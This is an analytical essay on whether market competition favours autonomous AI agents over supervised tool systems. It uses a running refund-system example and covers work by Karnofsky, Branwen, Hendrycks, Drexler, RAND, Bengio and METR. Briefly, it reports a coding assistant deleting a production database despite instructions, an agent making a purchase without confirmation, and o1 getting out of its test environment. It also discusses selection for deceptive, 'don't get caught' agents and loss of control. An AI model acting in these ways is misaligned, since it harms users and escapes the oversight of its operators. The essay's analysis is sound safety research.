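# Do commercial selection pressures steer AI toward safer or more dangerous architectures?

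## What is being selected, and what counts as safer

Companies sell AI systems that differ in how much they do without a person. Some answer questions, some carry out short steps under supervision, and some pursue a goal for hours or days with hardly any supervision. Customers and investors reward some of these kinds more than others, and those kinds become common. Whether they are also the safer ones is an open question. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, lists the effect of competition on the kinds of AI that companies build among the important questions economists have the tools to answer.

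A retailer that receives 100,000 refund requests a month might choose between systems from two vendors. One system checks each request against the order and drafts a decision, which a clerk then approves or changes. The other decides each request and pays refunds at any hour without human approval. Both systems may run on the same underlying model.

### Five features of an architecture

The retailer is choosing between architectures. An architecture is the design of a whole AI system: the model, how its developer trained it, its memory, its tools, and how much it does without approval. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, limits and checks. Much of the difference between the two refund systems is in the scaffold. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that practitioners increasingly recognize that safety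 is a property of the system at least as much as of the model.

Five features are enough to tell most designs apart.

| Feature | Drafting system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | A clerk approves every refund | The system pays refunds itself |
| Length of task | One request, then a person looks | A full day of requests |
| Lasting memory | Starts afresh each time | Keeps notes on customers and past decisions |
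| Readable reasoning | The clerk sees a written rationale | A log exists, but perhaps nobody reads it |
| Division into limited parts | The model can read orders but cannot pay | One component reads messages, decides and pays |

Readable reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a model writes in ordinary language and that people can inspect. A long-horizon design is meant for tasks with many dependent steps and little supervision. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a human expert would need. A vendor can design a system for long tasks that it does badly, so a long-horizon design may have a short time horizon.

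The features can vary separately. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a decision by the developer, distinct from how capable the system is. They grade it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable system that must consult its user before each action ranks low on their scale. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things a system can do, so a program that can call only a calculator but runs all day unwatched has a lot of autonomy and a narrow range. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which helps in comparing a self-driving car with a chatbot. The five features above are closer to product choices, since they are largely things a builder can change around a given model and a customer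 can pay for or refuse.

The drafting system is a tool AI, which returns an answer or plan and leaves a person to act on it. The autonomous system is an agent, which pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and calling functions, such as a search or a payment, in a loop. (These functions are also called "tools", and a tool AI may have some too.) In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Holden Karnofsky described both kinds of program as first calculating which action would score best on some measure. The tool then summarises that calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that wherever a programmer can separate these two steps, the same software can run either way, and that an advanced AI would be far safer as a tool.

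Few people use "agent" so strictly. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use, which is closer to the sense used here.

### Why freedom and length raise the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the research, says agents' failures can do more harm mainly because people have fewer chances to step in. A clerk who catches a bad draft loses a minute, but once an agent has paid a fraudster, the money may be gone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds that an agent may hand control back only after the consequential action has begun or finished.

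Errors also compound. If each of 100 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Lasting memory can make this worse. If a refund agent misreads the returns policy and saves its misreading as a note, it will apply the error to every later customer until someone notices.

An AI can also pursue a goal by unwanted means. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions and rewards that shape an AI to a contract, which can never cover every contingency. An agent told to keep complaints low, for example, could refund everyone. Explicit prohibitions do not always help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase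 without the user's confirmation.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule that the more control a user cedes, the greater the risk to people. Its scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on the program's flow to one that writes and runs its own code. The argument draws on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, so it is more a reasoned classification than a measurement.

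The rule also has exceptions, because the tool's safety depends on the person using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face one prompt after another stop reading what they approve. The paper links this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised trial with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which full delegation to an AI did better than combinations of AI and human.

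If the retailer's ten clerks each approve 500 drafts a day, they may let most of the bad ones through. An agent might well do less damage if it can pay no more than $100 per refund and the retailer can reverse its payments for a week. A well-constrained agent can therefore be safer than a poorly supervised tool, so the labels alone don't show which is safer.

### Two meanings of "safer"

People use "safer" in two senses. In one, a safer system makes fewer everyday errors, such as refusing a valid refund or paying the wrong amount. In the other, it is less likely to cause rare harm that is large or irreversible. For the retailer, that might be a fraud ring finding a message that always gets a request approved and using it to empty an account over a weekend. This second sense extends as far as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely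 difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and experts disagree sharply about it.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety (slips, falls, vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, over-pressure, explosions). BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. According to a Department of Energy (2007) advisory, alarms and gauges that could have warned the operators had failed for lack of repair. The case is good evidence that catastrophic risk can grow while the error rate looks reassuring. It is weaker evidence about the part commercial pressure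 played, because the panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever withheld safety spending to save money.

AI evaluation has a version of the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They define safety as limited severity when something fails, and they report it separately from the overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their severity scale still understates the range of harm, since it weighs the gravest violation only four times as much as the mildest, while a real disaster can be many thousands of times worse than a formatting slip.

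A market can reduce everyday errors while increasing the risk of disaster. Customers notice everyday errors within weeks, so vendors who reduce them win business, and customers who see fewer errors hand over more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that greater reliability since January 2025 has led to much wider commercial deployment. If an agent's chance of a disastrous action halves per task, but firms give it ten times as many unsupervised tasks, the expected number of disasters rises fivefold.

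### Selection without anyone selecting

A selection pressure is any regular difference in profit or growth that makes some designs spread and others disappear, whether or not anyone intends it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) takes its three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, heredity and differential propagation. All three have counterparts in the AI business. Vendors try different designs. They also build new systems from old ones, and *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) counts further training of an existing model, reuse of data and transfer of architecture as forms of inheritance. Systems that score well attract more use and funding, so more new systems are built from them.

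Unequal growth can shift market share from one kind of system to another even if no customer switches between them. If vendors of autonomous systems start with a tenth of the market and grow by 50% a year, while vendors of drafting systems start with the rest and grow by 10%, the two groups will have equal shares after about seven years.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* tested this process on a small scale. Agents built on language models answered arithmetic problems, and the experimenters made each new generation by copying the instructions of successful agents with variations. One market rewarded accuracy, another rewarded using few tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and a control condition had no rewards. The two market rules produced markedly different agents, even though the agents could not strategise against one another. However, arithmetic problems are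 very different from enterprise software, and the experimenters deliberately supplied every condition that selection needs.

Selection is the combined effect of many deliberate choices. Each retailer chooses a refund system for its own reasons, but none of them chooses how much of the industry will run on unsupervised agents. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will, at least at first, decide which AI systems receive computing resources and hence which lineages grow, so there is room to resist commercial pressure. But a vendor that refuses to sell a profitable design changes only its own products. If rivals sell the design and grow faster, the refusal covers a shrinking share of the market.

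Training is also a selection pressure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls it the most salient one acting on today's most powerful systems, since it adjusts a model step by step towards an objective. Commercial selection pressure acts on whole systems, which developers and users keep or discard.

### The condition for a design to spread

A simple expression brings these pieces together. A design spreads when

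V − C − λH

is larger for it than for its rivals. V is the design's value to the buyer, C is its cost, and H is the harm it can be expected to cause, to anyone. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the share of harm priced in: the fraction, from 0 to 1, of that harm for which the maker or buyer pays. At λ = 0 harm has no influence on which design wins. At λ = 1 the firm bears all of it.

Here is the retailer's choice in numbers. They are invented, and serve only to show how the expression works.

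| Invented figures, in thousands of dollars a month | Drafting system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Value, V | 100 | 110 |
| Cost, C | 55 | 20 |
| Everyday harm | 15 | 10 |
| Rare harm | 5 | 100 |
| Total expected harm, H | 20 | 110 |
| V − C − λH when λ = 0.2 | **41** | **68** |
| V − C − λH when λ = 0.8 | **29** | **2** |

The autonomous system is worth a little more because it answers at night. The drafting system costs more because of its ten clerks, who account for 50 of the 55. This part of the example is realistic. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that human oversight can add significant costs and undermine an agent's main advantage, its ability to work alone. The rare harm is a $10 million incident, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each month under the drafting system and a 1 in 100 chance under the autonomous one.

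The retailer buys the autonomous system when it pays for a fifth of the harm but keeps the clerks when it pays for four-fifths, although neither technology has changed. The choice switches at λ = 0.5, where 45 − 20λ equals 90 − 110λ.

A single λ hides the possibility that firms pay for one kind of harm and not the other. If the retailer pays for all the everyday harm and none of the rare harm, the drafting system comes to 30 and the autonomous one to 80, a wider gap than if the retailer paid for no harm at all (45 against 90). Making this retailer pay for ordinary mistakes therefore pushes it further towards the design with the larger catastrophic risk. Experience would not soon correct this, because with a 1-in-100 chance of a rare incident each month, the autonomous system has an 89% chance of getting through its first year without one, and all that time its everyday record looks better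 than the clerks'.

The outcome also depends on which designs are for sale. A third system might be an agent with a firm cap on what it can pay out, so that the worst incident costs $1 million instead of $10 million. If it has a value of 108, a cost of 25, and everyday and rare harm of 10 each, it beats the drafting system at every λ and beats the uncapped agent once λ exceeds about 0.08. Below that, the uncapped agent wins by at most $7,000 a month.

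## The argument that competition favours agents over tools

The autonomous system cost less because the retailer did not have to pay ten clerks. Several writers have argued that competition will likewise lead agents to displace tools in most trades, even where tools would be safer. Much of the argument arose in reply to Karnofsky's 2012 proposal that developers build advanced AI as tools.

### The tool proposal and Armstrong's reply

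Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best one and lets the driver take it or ask for another. He saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it has no quantity of its own to maximize. Practically all existing software could run this way, so he expected the same of very capable AI.

He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of rival teams. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents, so the right response was security measures against launching such systems. This was a good reply to the nonprofit he was criticising, which wanted to develop such a theory. But it mostly doesn't address the competitive argument, because it assumes the builders are reckless, and a retailer that replaces ten clerks is only cutting its costs.

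Karnofsky's own proposal contains a path from tool to agent. A tool that lacks data would recommend what to collect, and a person would decide whether to collect it. He wrote that developers could let the tool skip particular review steps once experience had shown that these worked as intended. This applied only to data collection, but a firm that did the same in every department would end up with an autonomous system without anyone having decided to adopt one.

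In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a different reason to doubt that tools would stay tools. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be faster and smarter than anyone else available, so for almost any goal the best plan includes letting the AI carry it out. If the retailer asked its drafting system for the cheapest way to process refunds, a correct answer might be to dismiss the clerks and connect the system to the payment account.

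One commenter objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would have no reason to create an agent. Another replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The discussion did not settle how far the conclusion applies beyond toy cases to real systems. A third commenter asked how anyone would stop people from adding agency to a tool when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". In this version of the argument, a series of reasonable customer requests is enough to turn a tool into an agent, even without a clever planner.

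### Branwen's two claims

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, made the fullest case that competition favours agents over tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen claims that agents are better than tools at acting, and also at learning and computing.

The claim about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person takes up a share h of that time, no improvement to the AI can make the process more than 1/h times as fast. Removing the person makes it 1/(1 − h) times as fast. If the AI and the clerk each need 30 seconds per refund, removing the clerk doubles the speed. Once a better AI needs only 3 seconds, the clerk accounts for 30 of the 33 seconds, and removing the clerk makes the process eleven times as fast.

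A retailer can avoid the delay by paying for more clerks to work in parallel, but this doesn't work when each step depends on the last. An agent that takes five seconds per step finishes a 100-step task in about eight minutes. If someone takes ten minutes to approve each step, the same task takes nearly 17 hours. The pressure to remove people is therefore greatest in long tasks, where unsupervised errors also compound.

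Branwen's examples include high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. When a fault occurred at the trading firm Knight Capital, losses mounted before people could find the problem and intervene. Knight bore most of the losses itself, so trading firms accept the risk of unsupervised failure even when much of the loss would be their own. Another example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess shows how a supervisor can become a liability, but removing people is easier to justify there because the rules are fixed and losing a game does no harm.

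Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but predicts that buyers will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

The claim about learning uses "action" in a much wider sense, which includes a neural network choosing which part of its input to attend to or how long to keep computing. It also includes a training program choosing the next example to learn from or adjusting the design of the network. Such choices can save a lot of effort. Suppose a system has to learn the order value, between $0 and $1,024, above which a retailer refuses refunds on opened goods. It needs on the order of a thousand random examples to place the cut-off within a dollar, but only ten if it can choose which values to ask about, because it can halve the range each time. In simple problems like this one, choosing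 the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Branwen also cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

The argument also has a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should match or exceed the best tool. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to make exploration worthwhile. The proof doesn't account for harm, or for the difficulty and expense of building either system. Branwen concedes that more agentic designs are harder to implement and may need far more computing power to train.

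Most of the actions in Branwen's list take place inside the computer. A model that chose its own training examples could still end up in a drafting system that can't make payments, so even if agency helps a model learn, competition won't necessarily favour agency in the product. The history of language models also complicates the argument, since they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a largely fixed body of text, and developers added training on rewards afterwards.

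The two kinds of agency may still be connected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs trained to be more effective tend to become more driven, whatever their engineers intended. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A single incident is little evidence of how often this happens. But if the general claim is right, a vendor could train a model for accuracy and sell it as a tool, and the model could still have habits the vendor didn't intend.

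### From agents to selfish agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety argues that competition will favour agents with bad traits. He starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of people, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. The definition is so broad that it almost guarantees part of the conclusion, since a successful refund agent that replaces a clerk counts as selfish. The more alarming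 part concerns deception, power-seeking and weak constraints.

Hendrycks argues for that part by comparing an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and sometimes something profitable that the first can't, so it will generally do better. This resembles Branwen's short proof, in which a system with more options can't do worse than one with fewer.

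A less constrained agent can lose to a more constrained one if buyers value the constraint. For example, a retailer may pay more for an agent that can't send anyone more than $100. Hendrycks's comparison works best where buyers can't observe a constraint or don't bear the harm it prevents. He gives a reason to expect such cases when he says that an AI that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful.

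Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions for selection (variation, heredity and differential propagation) and thinks AI will meet them easily, partly because he expects many different AIs rather than one. This is plausible, but it establishes only that some selection will occur. Its direction and strength depend on more, as the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, makes clear:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

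Here z is a trait, such as the share of decisions a system makes without approval, and z̄ is its average across the market. A design's growth factor is w, with average w̄. The first term measures whether designs with more of the trait grow faster. The second measures how much the trait changes from one version of a design to the next.

Suppose autonomous systems (z = 1) and drafting systems (z = 0) begin with equal shares and grow by 50% and 10% a year. The first term is 0.1/1.3, or about 0.08, so average autonomy rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. If developers add approval steps to every new autonomous version, lowering its z to 0.8, the second term is about −0.12. This outweighs the first term, so average autonomy falls from 0.50 to about 0.46 even though selection still favours the autonomous systems.

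The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) make a related objection to Hendrycks. They ask whether AI under human selection resembles evolution in the wild or domestication. A wild animal that attacks its rivals may leave more offspring, but a breeder can decline to breed from a dog that bites. People who choose among AI systems can likewise prefer docile ones, and market competition need not stop them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

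Domestication protects people only from traits that the breeder notices and cares about. Dog breeders selected for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. An AI buyer can notice rudeness much more easily than a tendency to conceal mistakes. Hendrycks also expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AIs, eventually including the design of new AIs, which would weaken the breeder's role. So the disagreement is largely about who will do the selecting, which may change over time. Experiments that put AI agents under artificial selection can test parts of the disagreement.

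### Drexler's bounded services

The main opposing case is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argues that there is surprisingly little practical incentive to build general agents that improve themselves and pursue goals of their own. Customers pay for services, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a bridge design, and care about their scope, quality, reliability, time and cost. No single service needs every ability an AI could have. When customers want something new, the supplier needs to develop another service, and AI can increasingly automate that development. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which could in principle cover every task at a superhuman level without any one system that does everything.

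He expects firms to work this way for ordinary engineering reasons. A developer can test a component separately, reuse it in another product and replace it when a better one appears. Independent systems can check one another's work. Developers can also limit what information each component has and how long it keeps it. A single agent would have to perform the same functions, but nobody could inspect them.

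Drexler also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks about selection. A component that uses computing power for anything outside its task is less efficient, so optimization for the task will tend to remove such activity. A refund checker that used half its computation to plan how to gain influence would lose to one that only checked refunds. This argument is persuasive for traits that use resources and bring in no sales. But flattery and addictiveness do bring in sales, and Drexler acknowledges that competition can produce systems that please people while harming them, much as it rewards viral news and foods that stimulate appetite.

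Drexler is arguing against a narrower class of agents than Branwen describes. CAIS can include agents if their tasks are bounded, and Drexler expects competition to push people to hand decisions to AI where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He and Branwen could both predict that the refund agent will sell. They disagree about whether the market will go on to favour one general agent with an open-ended goal.

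Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed Drexler's report with him, thinks competition might favour agents. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. When Ngo wrote the post, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that work. Different tasks also draw on the same faculties, so it may be cheaper to build those once, in one system.

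Drexler replies that coordination can itself be a service. Corporations already do things no individual can by dividing work among specialists and having managers connect the parts. Someone who runs a chemical plant needs only a little of what the chemists and accountants know. Drexler also cites a translation system in which one component sends sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The networks became specialised during training, and the arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

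The translation example supports the efficiency of specialization, but it also supports Ngo's argument, because the experts divided the work in peculiar ways that no engineer had specified, all within one trained system. Ngo objects to requiring people to specify or understand what each module does, which he expects to be uncompetitive, but not to modules themselves. Developments since 2019 fit neither view perfectly. Developers now build many different services on a few general models, and much of the division into limited parts happens in the scaffold.

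Ngo also argues that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, efficiency gives the firm a reason to do without the executive. The firm might then give the combined system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler replies that strategy, unlike missile defence, usually leaves time to think. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a person can choose quickly from a short list. Senior people will also want to keep their authority.

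That last point is convincing for chief executives, who have a say in whether they stay, but it doesn't protect the refund clerks, who have no say. Even for chief executives, choosing from a list is a weak check if they can't judge the options. Drexler himself finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevents it. He considers the deliberate creation of open-ended "money-maximizers" an especially difficult problem.

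### RAND's estimate of the prize

If agents do produce more, the size of the difference matters. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organization RAND compared two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that make people more productive. In Agent World, AI agents perform tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves, so computing power can become additional workers, including researchers. Sytsma used an endogenous growth model, in which technological progress depends on research effort within the economy, and ran it many times with varying assumptions.

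Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points in the median comparison. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, which is more than a steady gap of either size would produce. If Tool World grew by 2% a year, Agent World would be about 2.1 times as large after 20 years with the average gap, and about 1.65 times with the median gap. The higher figure probably reflects a minority of runs with explosive growth, since Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger in some of them.

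Agent World's growth advantage depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and on how much the economy invests in computing. It reached 25 points or more by 2045 where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, but partial adoption brought much smaller gains. Most of the advantage therefore comes from automating research almost completely, and an agent that handles refunds would contribute little to it.

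Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of agents and that neither transition costs nor policy seriously hinders their adoption. In terms of V − C − λH, the model estimates something like the value of agents to a whole society with H close to zero, so it can't show that agents are worth their risks. It also measures national output rather than profit, and competition may pass much of the gain on to customers. The incentive it describes is therefore clearer for a government deciding whether to restrict agents than for a vendor deciding what to sell.

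For that government, Sytsma estimates the average cost of forgoing Agent World at 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. Forgoing it would be justified only if safety and other benefits outside the model were worth at least that much. If a society valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of GDP, Agent World would have to raise the probability of one by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points to cancel the gain. The estimate is therefore compatible with both a strong commercial push towards agents and a good case for resisting it.

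### Whether a system without goals could compete

Both of RAND's worlds leave out designs that can act but have no agent at their core, such as Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace much of the danger to goals that no designer specified. A model may pick up such goals by imitating people, or through training that rewards its outputs for their effect on human evaluators. Their design therefore separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a scaffold of ordinary, auditable code, which takes any actions.

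Before training, software records most text as something that somebody said, so "a customer claimed that the parcel never arrived" stays distinct from "the parcel never arrived". The Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from updating initial beliefs on all the data. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, which is why Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, like steps in a proof, and the Predictor evaluates those too.

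Before the scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely harm is with and without it. If p₁ is the probability of harm after release and p₀ the probability after withholding, the scaffold withholds the output when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. Suppose a payment would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The left side is then about 4.6, so a threshold of 2 would block the payment.

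The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, given certain assumptions about how training behaves and how rare such Predictors are. The argument is that a Predictor could get serious harm past the guardrail only by underestimating it in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't reward that coordination. If a disaster required 50 errors in the same direction, each independent and with a 50% chance of occurring, the probability would be less than one in a thousand trillion. That figure depends heavily on independence, and a single flaw in a network could bias all 50 answers together. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

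A business could build a useful product on such a Predictor. The retailer's code could query it for the probability that a request is fraudulent, pay automatically when that is below 1%, and send the rest to a person. The system would run all night with very few clerks, so it would keep much of the advantage Branwen attributes to agents. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agentic system. If the retailer wrapped it in a loop that pursued profit by any available means, the Predictor might remain honest while the whole system became dangerous.

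The design is at a greater disadvantage in learning. A rival could train its model on which refund decisions saved money, but the Predictor is not allowed to learn from such rewards. The guardrail also adds computation, and when it withholds an output, the service isn't delivered. The size of these disadvantages is unknown. The paper sets requirements for the software that labels the data but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, and it treats competitive performance as a separate matter from safety.

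Selling Predictors would create another difficulty. The proposal excludes any process in which the results of deployment shape the selection of later Predictors, and a market is such a process. If customers preferred a Predictor whose answers reassured them, its vendor would grow and competitors would copy it, even if no training run had rewarded reassurance. A developer could follow the training rules exactly, and the market could still favour what those rules were meant to exclude. The effect might be slight, because selection among a few products is much weaker than the millions of small adjustments in training.

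### Which premises are empirical

Two steps in the argument for agents follow from logic alone. A system that can choose not to act can in principle do as well as one that never acts, and a trait becomes more common when those that have it grow faster, unless something offsets the effect. The other steps depend on facts that vary by industry.

One such fact is the value of human approval. The retailer's clerks cost 50 cents per request, so their approval pays for itself only if it prevents more than 50 cents per request in losses to the retailer. Approval could therefore be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for parcel tracking. Another such fact is whether agents finish long tasks reliably enough to keep their advantage in speed, since repairing a failed task may cost more than the approvals would have.

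Whether weakly constrained agents win depends on what buyers can detect and which harms they pay for. Drexler's forecast depends on whether systems with separate, understandable parts can match the price and quality of more integrated ones. Whether AI development stays closer to domestication depends on how much of the choosing and redesigning people still do.

To test the case for a disinterested Predictor, researchers would need to give a Predictor trained on fixed data and an agent trained on outcomes the same computing budget and the same refund requests, then compare their cost, accuracy and worst mistakes.

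## What long-running agents cost per completed task

A buyer whose agent succeeds half the time pays for two attempts, on average, to get one finished task, and also pays someone to check which attempts worked. Whether the agent is cheaper than a person therefore depends on how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on the prices of computing and checking. Most measurements come from software work.

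### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to calculate the agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that an agent typically runs for a fraction of the time a person would need.

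In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple model of these results. It concerns the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines with task length the way a radioactive isotope decays, and the 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then

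P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggested that this is because long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord accepted a correction, which he describes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis that lets the hazard rate rise or fall:

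P(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1 this is the constant-hazard model, and with k below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same k. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, the constant-hazard and falling-hazard versions give quite different predictions for tasks shorter or longer than 8 hours.

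| Agent with T₅₀ = 8 hours | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 12.5% | 26% |
| Longest task done with 80% success | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Longest task done with 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

The correction makes agents look better at very long tasks and worse at short ones, which matters commercially because a lot of work needs much better than a 50% chance of success. The 25-second estimate is unreliable, though. METR's curve, a log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly favours the Weibull, but concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain". The Weibull estimate for people, with k at about 0.37, gives someone with an 8-hour horizon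 a 99% horizon of a third of a second, which shows how unrealistic the extrapolation can be. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

The falling hazard may partly reflect the mix of tasks. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks are easier per hour than others, the average hazard will fall even when the hazard within each task is constant, because agents tend to fail the hard tasks early and the runs that remain are mostly on easier ones. This fits METR's description of an agent based on GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

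### What checking adds to the bill

If a buyer can repeat a task until it succeeds, the average cost is

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ P

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours at $120 an hour, or $960. An agent uses about $29 of computing per attempt, 3% of the person's cost, and succeeds half the time. Someone spends an hour checking each attempt, which costs another $120. Each success takes two attempts on average, so it costs about $298, of which $240 is for checking. Free computing would save only $58 per success, while halving the checking time would save $120. The agent is cheaper than the person as long as each check takes less than nearly four hours.

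The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That may not hold, since GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon in METR's tests. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. The first attempt still works half the time overall, but a buyer who keeps retrying will waste money on the tasks the agent can't do. With the costs above, the best policy is to give the task to a person after two failed attempts. This costs about $623 per task on average, a saving of 35% instead of 69%. A buyer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent would fail would save much more.

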